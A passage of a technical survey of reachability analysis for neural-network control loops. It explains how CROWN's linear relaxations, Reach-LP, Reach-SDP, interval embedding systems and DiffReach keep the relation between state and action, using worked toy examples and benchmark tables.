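Smaller cells are worth the extra computation only if the error falls quickly enough as they shrink. Jafarpour and colleagues measure how much wider a computed bound is than the true range. A bounding method has convergence rate α if this excess is at most a constant times wᵅ on boxes of width w. Ordinary interval arithmetic generally has rate 1, and bounds built from derivatives have rate 2. Halving the cell width therefore halves the excess for interval arithmetic and quarters it for derivative-based bounds.

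Decoupled analysis has rate 1 even if the output range is exact. In a linear loop, the excess width and the true width are both proportional to w, so the relative error in one step is the same for every set size. For the toy loop, the analysis gives an interval three times too wide whether the initial set is [−1, 1] or a millionth of that size.

If the controller is smooth, a linear relation between state and action gives a tighter bound than an interval alone. One such relation is the controller's tangent at the midpoint of a state interval of width w. If the controller's second derivative is at most L in absolute value on that interval, the tangent is wrong by at most Lw²/8. The analysis then keeps the linear part of the action as a function of the state and treats only this error as an independent interval.

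One example is the plant x+ = x + u with the controller u = −tanh(x), on intervals centred at 0.5. The second calculation in the table uses the tangent and the exact range of its error.

| Width of the state interval | True next width | Excess, decoupled | Excess, linear relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.087 | 0.626 | 0.0135 |
| 0.2 | 0.043 | 0.314 | 0.0035 |
| 0.1 | 0.021 | 0.157 | 0.0009 |

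Halving the interval's width halves the excess width of the decoupled result but divides the excess from the linear relation by almost four. At a width of 0.1, the decoupled result is about eight times too wide, and the result from the linear relation is off by about 4%.

ReLU networks are an exception because they have kinks, and the result for derivative-based bounds assumes a continuously differentiable function. On an interval of width w centred at zero, the tightest pair of parallel lines around ReLU(x) is x/2 and x/2 + w/4. The gap between them is proportional to w, so the rate drops to 1. The gap is still half the width of the output range, [0, w/2].

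A ReLU network is exactly linear on any region without a kink, so a linear relation between state and output can describe it there without error. Smaller cells therefore help by confining the error to the cells that contain kinks. With one state coordinate, the number of these cells stays limited as the grid gets finer. With several coordinates, the kinks form surfaces, so a finer grid has more cells that contain kinks, although they make up a smaller share of the total.

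### When larger sets loosen the network bounds

In the linear examples, the growth factor is the same for every set size, but with a real network it can rise as the set grows. Everett and colleagues point out in their journal paper that large state sets loosen the linear bounds on the network, which loosens the reachable sets.

If the input to a ReLU neuron lies in [0.1, 0.3], the neuron passes it through unchanged and a linear bound is exact. If earlier errors widen this interval to [−0.1, 0.5], it contains the kink at zero, and the lowest straight line above the function on the interval is too high by 0.083 at that point. This new error widens the next state set, which may cause the input intervals of more neurons to include their kinks.

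For a smooth controller with a linear relation, a simple model of this feedback is

w+ = gw + cw²

where g is the growth factor for very small sets and c measures the curvature of the controller and its effect on the plant. If g is less than 1, sets narrower than (1 − g)/c shrink and wider ones grow faster and faster. With g = 0.5 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.5. An initial width of 0.4 falls to 0.19 in four steps, while an initial width of 0.6 rises to 1.42. Taylor models can run away in a similar manner when their remainders grow, as the section on POLAR explains.

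Because of the threshold, a single cut prevents the blow-up here. Cutting the interval of width 0.6 in half gives two cells of width 0.3, and both shrink from the first step on. For the decoupled double integrator, no number of initial cuts can prevent the blow-up.

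## Reach-LP: linear bounds on the action as a function of the state

So far, every calculation that kept the relation between state and action used a controller simple enough to write as a formula. For a trained network, a program has to compute a relation that provably holds. Reach-LP, the method of Everett and colleagues, bounds the network's output everywhere on the current state set with two linear functions of the state, one above and one below, called a linear relaxation. The method substitutes these functions, instead of an output range, into the plant's dynamics, so the feedback can cancel the plant's own motion before the method computes the most extreme next state.

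The relaxation comes from CROWN, an algorithm that Zhang, Weng and colleagues designed for image classifiers in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). They wanted to prove that small changes to an image cannot change the predicted class, which requires only a range for each output. To find that range, CROWN first computes linear functions of the input that bound the output, and Reach-LP uses those functions directly.

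### Bounding one ReLU

Suppose a ReLU neuron's input z lies between p and q. If this interval does not contain the kink at zero, the neuron is linear on it, and the upper and lower bounding lines coincide.

If it does contain the kink, the best upper line is the chord that joins the two ends of the graph:

ReLU(z) ≤ q(z − p)/(q − p)

For the lower line, any slope s between 0 and 1 is valid:

ReLU(z) ≥ sz

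On [−1, 1], the chord is (z + 1)/2. A lower bound with slope 0 is exact for negative inputs and too low for positive ones, and the reverse is true for slope 1.

Zhang and colleagues choose the slope s that minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. This area, (1 − s)q²/2 + sp²/2, is linear in s, so it is smallest at s = 1 if q is at least as large as |p|, and at s = 0 otherwise. An earlier algorithm, Fast-Lin, gave the lower line the same slope as the chord. For large image classifiers, the adaptive choice let CROWN certify perturbations up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin.

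Smooth activation functions such as tanh need different bounding lines. If the function is convex or concave over the whole interval, a chord bounds it on one side and a tangent on the other. If the interval contains zero, where tanh changes from convex to concave, CROWN uses two lines that each pass through one endpoint of the curve and are tangent to it on the other side of zero.

### Passing the lines back through the layers

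CROWN combines the lines for individual neurons by working backwards from the output. To find an upper bound on the action, it does the following:

1. Write the action as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each of those outputs with a line in that neuron's input. Use the upper line if the weight is positive and the lower line if it is negative.
3. Write each neuron's input as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and collect the terms that belong to the same neuron.
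4. Repeat until only the state remains.

A lower bound works the same way with the two lines exchanged.

Collecting terms avoids the dependency problem inside the network. Take a neuron in the second layer whose input is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. This sum is |x|, so it never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each term by 1 and therefore the sum by 2. The backward pass replaces the terms with their linear upper bounds, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to exactly 1 because x cancels.

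CROWN needs the input interval of every neuron before it can choose the lines. It computes these intervals by running the same backward pass on the part of the network leading up to each neuron. For a network with m layers of n neurons, the total work grows as m²n³. This is fast enough that Zhang and colleagues bounded a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core.

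### From the action to the next state

For a controller with one action, the relaxation has the form

k₁x + d₁ ≤ N(x) ≤ k₂x + d₂

where k₁ and k₂ are rows of slopes, one per state coordinate. These bounds hold only on the set for which CROWN computed them, so Reach-LP computes new ones at every control step.

Let the plant be x+ = Ax + Bu. Reach-LP describes the next set by its faces, each of which limits the state in a chosen direction a. For a box, the directions are the coordinate axes. The quantity to bound is

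a · x+ = aAx + aBu

The number aB measures how the action moves the state in that direction. If it is positive, a larger action pushes the state further out, so the upper line gives the worst case, and if it is negative, the lower line does. With several actions, Reach-LP selects the line for each one separately.

The double integrator has B = [0.5, 1]. Both entries are positive, so Reach-LP uses the upper line to find the largest position or the largest speed. A set with slanted faces might also need the largest value of position minus speed. In that direction aB is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so Reach-LP uses the lower line.

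Substituting the chosen line, with slope k and constant d, gives a single linear function of the state:

a(A + Bk)x + aBd

Each state coordinate now has a single coefficient that combines the plant and controller terms, so terms with opposite signs cancel. A decoupled analysis would maximise aAx and aBu separately and add the results, which produced the sum |a| + |bk| in the earlier linear example.

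The last step is to maximise this function over the current set. If the set has flat faces, this is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that solvers handle quickly. For a box with centre c and half-widths h, the extended paper by Everett and colleagues gives the maximum of mx as mc + |m|h, with the absolute value taken entry by entry. This formula gives the same sets as the solver, and for the double integrator it reduced the time for five steps from 0.229 to 0.017 seconds.

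### The toy loop under linear bounds

In the toy loop, the action is 0.5 ReLU(−x) − 0.5 ReLU(x), and both neurons have inputs in [−1, 1]. For an upper bound on the action, the first neuron needs its upper line, (1 − x)/2, and the second needs its lower line, sx. The result is

u ≤ −(0.25 + 0.5s)x + 0.25

By symmetry, the lower bound has the same slope and the constant −0.25. Adding x to the upper bound gives

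x+ ≤ (0.75 − 0.5s)x + 0.25

This is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5s. The next set therefore depends on s:

| Lower slope s | Output range | Next set, decoupled | Next set, Reach-LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−1, 1] |
| 0.5 | [−0.75, 0.75] | [−1.75, 1.75] | [−0.75, 0.75] |
| 1 | [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] | [−0.5, 0.5] |

The slope s = 0 gives the exact output range but the worst Reach-LP result, because the upper line meets the true action at x = −1, where the action is largest. The slope s = 1 makes the output range twice as wide as necessary but gives the exact next set, because the upper line meets the true action at x = 1, where the next state is largest. That line is too high by 0.5 at x = −1, but this does not loosen the bound on the next state, because the next state there is far below its maximum.

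The choice of s matters more over many steps, since each step multiplies the width by 1 − s/2. With s = 0, the computed set stays at [−1, 1]. After ten steps, it shrinks to about [−0.056, 0.056] with s = 0.5, and to about [−0.001, 0.001] with s = 1, where it remains exact. Keeping a linear relation therefore does not guarantee that the analysis captures the contraction.

CROWN's adaptive rule selects s = 1 on [−1, 1] only because the negative and positive sides are equally long. On the smaller set [−1, 0.9], the neuron that computes ReLU(x) has a longer negative side, so the rule gives it a slope of 0. The computed next set is [−0.5, 0.9], although the true one is [−0.5, 0.45]. In the next step the positive side is longer, and the rule halves only that side. The computed set therefore shrinks at half the true rate, because the rule minimises the area under a neuron's graph rather than the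 next state.

### Choosing the slopes for the loop

α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN described by Akinwande and colleagues, tunes the slopes with gradient methods instead of fixing them in advance. In the toy loop, tuning them for the tightest output range would give s = 0, while tuning for the tightest next-state range would give s = 1. The tuning helps a reachability analysis only if its objective includes the plant.

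One way to include it is to give the verifier the entire loop. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) treats f(x, N(x)) as one graph of elementary operations, which includes the plant's additions and multiplications as well as the neurons. The backward pass then starts at the next state instead of at the action.

For a linear plant with one action, the resulting bound has the same form as in Reach-LP. With several actions, it can be tighter. Suppose a network has two outputs that both equal ReLU(x), and the plant subtracts one from the other, so the difference is always 0. Reach-LP bounds the two actions separately, so it subtracts a lower line from an upper line and can get a value as high as 1. A backward pass from the next state first adds the shared neuron's two weights, 1 and −1, which cancel. Zhang and colleagues already recommended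 the same approach for comparing two class scores in a classifier, by bounding their difference instead of each score.

### Reach-SDP

The method that Everett and colleagues set out to speed up also keeps the relation. Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, describe each ReLU with output y and input z by three conditions:

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y² = zy

Together these constraints are exact, since the last one forces y to be either 0 or z. Further inequalities connect pairs of neurons. They hold because a ReLU's output never falls as its input rises and never changes faster than its input.

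Reach-SDP takes a weighted sum of these conditions and similar ones that describe the current state set, and searches for weights for which the sum proves that no next state lies beyond a given face. Finding the weights that give the tightest face is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which the unknowns form a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. The state and all neurons appear in the same matrix, so the plant and the network use the same x.

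In the toy loop, these conditions are enough to prove the exact bound without choosing a slope. Let y = ReLU(−x) and t = x + y. Since ReLU(x) ≥ x, the next state is at most t/2. The third condition gives y² = −xy, so ty = 0 and t² = tx. Because tx is at most (t² + x²)/2, t² ≤ x² ≤ 1, and the next state is at most 0.5.

The drawback is the size of the matrix, which has a row for every state coordinate and every neuron. Hu and colleagues tested the method on a double integrator whose network had hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons. Using sets with eight faces, they proved that every state in the initial set reaches the goal box within six steps. They also verified one second of flight for a quadrotor whose network had 64 hidden neurons, using ellipsoids because choosing good faces is hard in six dimensions.

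Deeper networks take much longer to analyse with Reach-SDP, but depth has little effect on Reach-LP's runtime. Everett and colleagues trained controllers with one to ten hidden layers of five neurons each. Reach-LP took between 0.6 and 0.74 seconds on each, while Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds on the deepest.

### The double-integrator experiments

To compare tightness, they ran both methods for five steps on the double integrator, using a ReLU network with two hidden layers of five neurons each. They measured error as the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus 1, so an error of 0 would mean the two areas are equal. In some runs they split the initial set into 16 cells.

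Their conference paper and the extended journal version report the following results, with times in seconds:

| Method | Error, conference | Time | Error, journal | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled, range from CROWN | not tested | | 654,556 | 0.023 |
| Decoupled, simulation-guided range | not tested | | 70,218 | 0.888 |
| Reach-LP | 848 | 0.63 | 1,590 | 0.017 |
| Reach-LP, 16 cells | 19.87 | 9.87 | 34 | 0.263 |
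| Reach-SDP | 206 | 20.31 | 207 | 42.57 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 cells | 19.35 | 347.14 | 12 | 670.26 |

These errors look very large partly because the controller has shrunk the true set to a tiny area by the fifth step. If the box is too wide by the same factor in both directions, an error of 848 means it is about 29 times too wide, and an error of 19.87 means about 4.6 times. In the conference paper, every method except Reach-LP without splitting gave bounds tight enough to verify the task.

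In that paper, Reach-LP was about 32 times faster than Reach-SDP and about four times looser. With 16 cells, Reach-LP was about ten times tighter than unsplit Reach-SDP and took half the time. The abstract gives these two ratios correctly, but the figure caption swaps them, giving a tenfold gain in speed and a twofold gain in tightness. When both methods used 16 cells, their errors were almost the same, and Reach-LP was 35 times faster.

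Two decoupled baselines in Everett and colleagues' journal paper show the effect of decoupling. The conference results don't measure this effect because Reach-LP and Reach-SDP both keep the relation between state and action. The first baseline runs CROWN just as Reach-LP does, but passes only the output range to the plant. After five steps, its computed set has about 410 times the area of Reach-LP's, or about 20 times the width in each direction if both widths grow by the same factor. The baseline is no faster than Reach-LP, because CROWN computes the linear functions before it produces the range.

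The second baseline tightens the output range by splitting the network's input set into cells, guided by simulation, until the range is accurate to a chosen resolution. This reduces the error about ninefold but takes roughly 40 times as long, and the resulting set still has 44 times the area of Reach-LP's.

Some of the factor of 410 comes from looser CROWN bounds on the wider sets, although the lost dependency is what causes this. The factor was also measured on only one plant and one small network. The absolute errors can be compared only within one paper, because Reach-LP's error nearly doubled between the two versions while Reach-SDP's hardly changed. The journal caption gives Reach-LP as 4,000 times faster than Reach-SDP, but its table gives a factor of about 2,500.

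### Noise and larger plants

Reach-LP can also include sensor errors and random disturbances with known bounds. A disturbance of the plant is independent of the state, so adding it as an interval loses no dependency. With a sensor error e, the network receives x + e instead of x. Substituting this into the chosen line with slope k turns the term kx into kx + ke, so the slope still multiplies the true state and only ke becomes an independent term.

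In the toy loop with a sensor error of up to 0.1, the true next set is [−0.55, 0.55]. CROWN has to bound the network on the wider interval [−1.1, 1.1]. With s = 1, Reach-LP then gives [−0.6, 0.6].

Everett and colleagues tested Reach-LP on a quadrotor model with three position and three velocity coordinates, and a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The model is linear because the actions are the tangents of the pitch and roll angles instead of the angles. The sensor error was up to 0.001 in each coordinate and the disturbance up to 0.005. Reach-LP took 4.89 seconds to compute boxes for 12 steps of 0.1 seconds each, and the boxes stayed close enough to the simulated states to be useful. The formula for boxes later reduced the computation time to 0.11 seconds.

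Hu and colleagues' formulation of Reach-SDP has no terms for noise, so its sets carry no guarantee when there is noise. It would also have difficulty with the largest plant in the journal paper, a model of a space station component with 270 state coordinates and three actions. Reach-LP analysed this plant in about 25 seconds.

### Limits on the action

Real actuators have limits, so a plant often receives a clipped version of the network's output. The conference version of Reach-LP caps the upper line at the upper limit and raises the lower line to the lower limit. The program stops with an error if a line crosses the opposite limit, but this did not happen in the experiments.

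The journal version uses an idea from Hu and colleagues, who write the clipping as two extra ReLU layers. For limits u₁ and u₂, with v as the network's raw output, the clipped action is

u = u₂ − ReLU(u₂ − u₁ − ReLU(v − u₁))

CROWN can then treat the clipping as part of the network. Everett and colleagues advise a lower slope of 0 for the added neurons, so that the bounds on the action never exceed the limits. They also note that relaxing two more ReLUs makes the bounds looser.

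The loss can be severe in the toy loop. Suppose the actuator limits the action to [−0.4, 0.4]. The true next set is then [−0.6, 0.6], because the state x = 1 moves to 0.6. With slopes of 0 for the added neurons, the bounds on the action become the constants −0.4 and 0.4. These bounds no longer depend on the state, so the computed next set is [−1.4, 1.4], the same as in a decoupled analysis.

A lower slope of 1 for every neuron, with exact input intervals, gives

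u ≤ −0.675x + 0.275

At x = −1 this bound is 0.95, more than twice the largest action the actuator allows. But at x = 1 it is exact, and the computed next set is exactly [−0.6, 0.6]. As with the unclipped network, a bound can be very loose on the action and still give the tightest next set. The advice to use a slope of 0 makes sense for reporting a valid range of actions, but a reachability analysis could try both slopes and keep the tighter result for each face.

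### Working backwards from a target

The journal paper also uses the linear bounds in the opposite direction, to find starting states that certainly lead into a target set. For this purpose the computed set has to be too small rather than too large, so that every state in it is a safe place to start. The method has three parts:

1. Find a box that contains every state from which some permitted action leads into the target.
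2. Compute the linear relaxation of the network on this box.
3. Keep the states for which every action between the two lines leads into the target.

Keeping the relation between action and state matters just as much here. In the toy loop, take [−0.5, 0.5] as both the target and the range of permitted actions. The states that lead into the target are exactly [−1, 1], since the controller halves every state. An analysis that uses only the output range can keep a state only if all actions from −0.5 to 0.5 lead into the target, which is true only of x = 0. Linear bounds with s = 0 give [−1/3, 1/3], and with s = 1 they give the exact set, [−1, 1].

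Everett and colleagues tried this on the double integrator for a single step. A coarse grid left visible gaps in the set of starting states, because CROWN's bounds were loose on large cells and some cells yielded no states. Finer grids filled most of the gaps.

### Where the relation ends

Reach-LP keeps the relation between state and action only within a control step. At the end of the step, it encloses the next states in a box, or in a polytope whose face directions the user chooses. The next step starts from that set alone, so the analysis loses the link between each state and the initial state that led to it, along with any link between coordinates that the set's shape cannot represent.

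In the toy loop, enclosing the next set in a box adds no error, because an interval represents that set exactly. In the double integrator with a linear controller, the upper and lower linear bounds coincide, so Reach-LP on boxes gives the same results as the earlier box calculation that kept the relation between action and state. The wrapping effect therefore remains.

Using sets with more faces reduces this loss. Everett and colleagues compared sets with 4, 8 and 35 faces and found that more faces made the sets tighter, while computing time grew in proportion to the number of faces. But they chose the directions of the faces in advance, and in high dimensions it is hard to know which directions will matter.

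Another option is to analyse several steps together. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* distinguishes concrete analysis, which encloses the states in a new box after each step, from symbolic analysis, which encodes several steps as one problem. In the journal paper, Everett and colleagues suggest computing sets for several steps at once to limit the accumulated error, but leave it to future work. With a linear controller, encoding the steps together would remove the wrapping effect, since the encoding would contain the exact product of the matrices. With a neural network, the problem contains one copy of the network per step, so a longer horizon makes it larger and adds neurons to relax.

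A compromise is to carry a linear function from step to step instead of a box. This is easier if the upper and lower bounds on the action have the same slope, because the action is then one linear function of the state plus an error interval. Shen and Chou impose this condition on CROWN so that the network's output has the same form as their description of the plant's state. This can loosen the bounds within a single step, since CROWN can no longer set the two slopes independently, but the next step starts from a relation instead of only a set.

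## Linear bounds with nonlinear and continuous-time plants

Reach-LP needs a plant with a linear difference equation. Substituting a linear bound on the action then gives a linear function of the state, which is easy to maximise over a box. Many real plants don't have this form. A car's motion depends on the sine and cosine of its heading, and a differential equation gives only the state's rate of change, not a formula for the next state.

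Jafarpour and colleagues deal with both problems by using a box that moves continuously in time. Their method bounds how fast each side has to move to keep every trajectory inside, and it incorporates the relation between state and action into those bounds.

### Inclusion functions and embedding systems

An inclusion function takes a box and returns an interval guaranteed to contain every value of a given function on that box. If the box has lower corner y and upper corner z, an inclusion function G for g satisfies

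G_low(y, z) ≤ g(x) ≤ G_high(y, z) for every x between y and z

*Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) points out that a function has many inclusion functions and that they may be loose. The minimal one gives the exact range but requires solving an optimisation problem for every box. A natural inclusion function replaces each elementary operation in a formula with its interval version, which takes little computation but suffers from the dependency problem. For a neural network, evaluating CROWN's linear bounds over the box gives an inclusion function.

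The embedding system uses these bounds to move the box. For a plant with n state coordinates it has 2n, namely the two corners y and z. If f is the closed loop's rate of change, the corners follow

dyᵢ/dt = lower bound on fᵢ over the face xᵢ = yᵢ
dzᵢ/dt = upper bound on fᵢ over the face xᵢ = zᵢ

This is sound because a trajectory can leave a box only through a face. When the trajectory touches the face xᵢ = zᵢ, its i-th coordinate grows no faster than zᵢ does, so it stays inside. One simulation of the embedding system therefore encloses all trajectories from the initial box.

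Jafarpour and colleagues proved that the minimal inclusion function gives the tightest boxes of any embedding system built this way. Those boxes can still exceed the reachable set by an amount proportional to the width of the initial set, because boxes are subject to the wrapping effect.

### Two ways to insert the controller

The interconnection-based construction evaluates the network's bounds separately on each face and passes the resulting action interval to the plant's inclusion function. This recovers part of the lost dependency, because one state coordinate is fixed on each face, but the other coordinates still vary independently of the action. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan inserted CROWN's bounds into an embedding system in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023), before they developed the alternative.

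The interaction-based construction adds the slopes of the plant and the network before it computes any interval. For a linear plant dx/dt = Ax + Bu, let Kx + d be the linear upper bound on Bu. As in Reach-LP, it uses the network's upper line where an entry of B is positive and the lower line where it is negative. The upper corner then moves according to

- interconnection: dz/dt = (A⁺ + K⁺)z + (A⁻ + K⁻)y + d
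- interaction: dz/dt = (A + K)⁺z + (A + K)⁻y + d

Here M⁺ contains the diagonal and all positive entries of a matrix M, and M⁻ contains the negative entries off the diagonal. The lower corner follows the same pattern with the bounds exchanged.

Jafarpour and colleagues explain the difference between the formulas by how one coordinate affects another. A positive off-diagonal entry means that raising one coordinate speeds up another, and a negative entry means that it slows the other down. The interconnection-based construction separates positive and negative effects for the plant and the controller individually, so an entry of 1 in A and an entry of −3 in K both widen the box. The interaction-based construction adds the entries to get −2 before separating the effects.

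This is the earlier difference between |a| + |bk| and |a + bk|, but it now affects only the off-diagonal entries. With a single state coordinate, the two constructions agree in continuous time. A discrete-time step has no faces to use, so the interconnection formula loses as much precision in discrete time as a decoupled analysis does. The interaction formula for linear plants gives the same bounds as Reach-LP.

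### A two-state plant worked both ways

The stable plant from the earlier invariant-box example shows how much the order of these operations matters. Its equations are dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, with u = −3x₁ − 3x₂. On the upper face x₂ = q of the box [−p, p] × [−q, q], the two constructions bound the rate of x₂ as follows:

- Interconnection adds the largest plant term, p − 2q, to the largest action, 3p − 3q. The sum is 4p − 5q.
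- Interaction first simplifies the rate to −2x₁ − 5q, whose largest value is 2p − 5q.

The box is invariant if the bounds allow no outward movement at any face. The x₁ faces require p/q to be at least 1/2 with either interconnection or interaction. The x₂ faces allow p/q up to 5/4 with interconnection and up to 5/2, the exact limit, with interaction. A decoupled analysis yielded no invariant box.

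The same formulas also show how quickly the boxes shrink. The table starts from half-widths of (1, 1).

| Analysis | Long-run behaviour | Half-widths after one time unit |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | grows like e²ᵗ | (2.99, 11.8) |
| Interconnection | shrinks like e⁻ᵗ | (0.37, 0.37) |
| Interaction | shrinks like e⁻¹·⁴⁴ᵗ | (0.26, 0.15) |
| Exact set, enclosed once at the end | shrinks like e⁻³ᵗ | (0.11, 0.08) |

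Without any controller, the half-widths would also be (0.37, 0.37), so the interconnection-based analysis shows no benefit from the feedback on this box, although it avoids the false instability of the decoupled analysis. The interaction-based analysis shows some of the benefit. Because this loop is linear and the analysis uses its exact matrix, the remaining excess, about a factor of two, comes from the wrapping effect.

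For linear plants, Jafarpour and colleagues proved that the interaction-based box always lies inside the interconnection-based one. They have no such guarantee for nonlinear plants.

### Extending the cancellation to nonlinear plants

A nonlinear plant has no fixed matrices A and B, so the interaction-based construction uses bounds on the plant's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives. It expands the plant around a corner of the box of states and actions.

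Measuring differences in state or action from the lowest corner makes them all nonnegative, so the largest possible derivative gives a valid upper bound. Differences from the midpoint can have either sign, so no single slope would work everywhere.

Take a nonlinear version of the toy loop, x+ = x + sin(u), with u = −x/2 and x in [−1, 1]:

1. The lowest corner is x = −1, u = −0.5, where the plant gives −1.479. This combination never occurs in the real loop, but the expansion only needs it as a reference point.
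2. The derivative with respect to x is 1. The derivative with respect to u is cos(u), which lies between 0.878 and 1.
3. The upper bound is therefore x+ ≤ −1.479 + (x + 1) + (u + 0.5).
4. Substituting u = −x/2 gives x+ ≤ 0.021 + x/2, which is at most 0.521.

Using 0.878 instead of 1 for the derivative gives a lower bound of −0.602. Expanding around the highest corner gives [−0.521, 0.602], and the intersection of the two intervals is the exact next set, [−0.521, 0.521]. A decoupled analysis gives [−1.479, 1.479].

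Jafarpour and colleagues also found that intersecting the results from a few corners can tighten the bounds considerably with little computation. Another refinement changes one coordinate at a time, so each derivative has to be bounded over only part of the box.

The weakness of this construction is its reliance on the Jacobian bounds. As the box grows, the derivatives vary more and the combined slope becomes less certain. The interconnection-based construction does not need Jacobian bounds and accepts any inclusion function for the plant.

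The embedding system also assumes that the controller responds to the current state. With a zero-order hold, the control action depends on the last measured state. Jafarpour and colleagues say that the interconnection-based construction extends easily to this case, but the interaction-based one needs an extra error bound.

Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025), in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, apply an embedding system to controllers that solve an optimisation problem for each action. They train a network to imitate the controller, compute boxes that bound the plant's states under the network, then enlarge the boxes to cover the difference between trajectories under the network and under the original controller. Their formulas bound the plant's own motion and the network's contribution separately before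 adding them, so opposing effects between different coordinates do not fully cancel.

### What the measurements isolate

Jafarpour and colleagues compared the constructions on a bicycle model with four state coordinates and two actions. The controller was a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained to steer around an obstacle. All runs used the same small initial box, a horizon of 1.5 seconds and Euler integration with steps of 0.125 seconds.

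The decoupled analysis was the fastest but had low accuracy. The interconnection-based analysis was more accurate and only slightly slower. The interaction-based analysis was even more accurate over short horizons. However, it was notably slower, and its accuracy deteriorated over longer horizons, which the paper attributes to looser Jacobian bounds. The version that changes one coordinate at a time was significantly more accurate and had a similar runtime.

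Comparing the decoupled and interconnection-based runs is close to a controlled test of the lost dependency. Both use the same plant, network, network verifier and plant inclusion function, so the improvement comes from bounding the action face by face. The interaction-based run also changes the plant's inclusion function from a natural one to a Jacobian-based one, so its gains and losses reflect both changes. The paper plots the accuracy but doesn't report box widths, so the size of each effect is hard to state.

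The interconnection-based construction was enough for the competition's adaptive cruise control and spacecraft docking problems, which took 0.40 and 0.24 seconds to analyze. For the TORA cart, Jafarpour and colleagues used interaction-based bounds from four corners, intersected them with the interconnection-based bounds, and added two redundant state coordinates. The analysis took 5.6 seconds. They could not verify the remaining benchmarks because the excess accumulated over the long horizons.

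The largest test is a platoon of vehicles moving in a plane, each with two position and two velocity coordinates. A neural network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons controls the leader, and every other vehicle follows the one ahead using a conventional tracking formula. The table gives runtimes in seconds for 1.5 seconds of motion. POLAR and JuliaReach are existing tools that enclose the plant's states in Taylor models.

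| Vehicles | State coordinates | Interconnection | Interaction | POLAR | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 9.35 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.40 | 1.37 | 14.2 | 12.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.57 | 3.14 | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 9.74 | 316 | failed |
| 50 | 200 | 2.42 | 46.4 | 4,256 | failed |

With nine vehicles, the interaction-based boxes were visibly tighter than the interconnection-based ones. They also take longer to compute, from about twice the interconnection-based runtime for one vehicle to 19 times for 50.

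The platoon tests how the methods scale with the size of the plant, not the controller, since there is only one network regardless of how many vehicles follow. POLAR and JuliaReach had a slightly easier problem, without the disturbances or the smooth limit on acceleration. However, they bound the error of solving the differential equation, whereas the guarantee for embedding systems applies to the exact trajectory of the corners, which Euler integration only approximates.

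### The whole loop as one computation graph

For discrete-time plants, the α,β-CROWN verifier can do this substitution automatically, because Li and colleagues give it the entire loop as one graph. The verifier has linear bounds for the plant's sines, cosines and products as well as for the network's activation functions.

Products are common in plant models, for example when the effect of steering depends on speed. For the plant x+ = x + xu, with u = −x/2 and x in [0, 1], the true next set is [0, 0.5]. A decoupled analysis bounds the product xu by [−0.5, 0] and gives [−0.5, 1].

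The verifier has two upper bounds available for the product on this box, which both follow from the McCormick envelopes, the standard linear bounds on a product:

- xu ≤ u − 0.5x + 0.5
- xu ≤ 0

After substituting u = −x/2, the bound with slopes becomes 0.5 − x. Adding the plant's x term cancels the state and gives x+ ≤ 0.5, which is exact. The constant bound gives only x+ ≤ 1. The best lower bound, xu ≥ −0.5x, gives x+ ≥ 0.5x, so x+ ≥ 0. As with the ReLU slopes in Reach-LP, the bound that keeps the relation to x bounds the next state more tightly, although the constant bound gives the exact maximum of the product.

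If the bounds are too loose, α,β-CROWN splits the initial box and repeats the calculation on each part. One of its rules splits the coordinate with the largest product of slope and width, because the bound varies most along that coordinate. Each part keeps its own linear relation, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once.

Like Reach-LP, the tutorial's basic method keeps the relation between controller outputs and plant states only within a step, then starts the next step from a box. The tutorial covers reachability only for discrete-time systems, so a plant described by a differential equation first needs a discrete-time model, and the guarantee applies to that model.

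### Passing a linear relation to a Taylor model

Shen and Chou carry the relation across steps and also handle differential equations directly. Their tool, DiffReach, uses CROWN for the network and Taylor models for the plant. At the start of a control step, it describes the state as

x = c + As + r

where s is a vector of unknowns, c and A are constants, and r is any value in the remainder interval.

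CROWN normally expects a box of independent inputs. DiffReach therefore adds the formula for x to the front of the network, so that the inputs are s and r, which do form a box. With equal slopes for the upper and lower bounds, the result has the form

u = c′ + Ps + r′

The state and the action now depend on the same s, so the plant analysis keeps a linear relation from the network analysis, and terms shared by the state and the action can cancel. The tool can also use a Taylor model that is nonlinear in time, but it replaces the nonlinear term with an interval before applying CROWN.

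The remainders do not keep this relation. In the toy loop, suppose x = s + r, with r between −ρ and ρ. The true action is −s/2 − r/2, so the next state is s/2 + r/2. DiffReach passes on the action as −s/2 + r′, where r′ is a new interval of half-width ρ/2. The part that depends on s halves correctly, but the remainder's half-width becomes 1.5ρ instead of 0.5ρ. The remainder loses the same dependency as in a decoupled analysis, though this matters little while the remainder is small.

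Shen and Chou say that related tools pass only intervals between the controller and plant analyses, for example by converting a Taylor model to an interval before running CROWN. This does not seem true of all of them. According to its documentation, *CROWN Reach* symbolically combines its Taylor models with CROWN's linear bounds, so its plant analysis also receives a relation between controller outputs and plant states.

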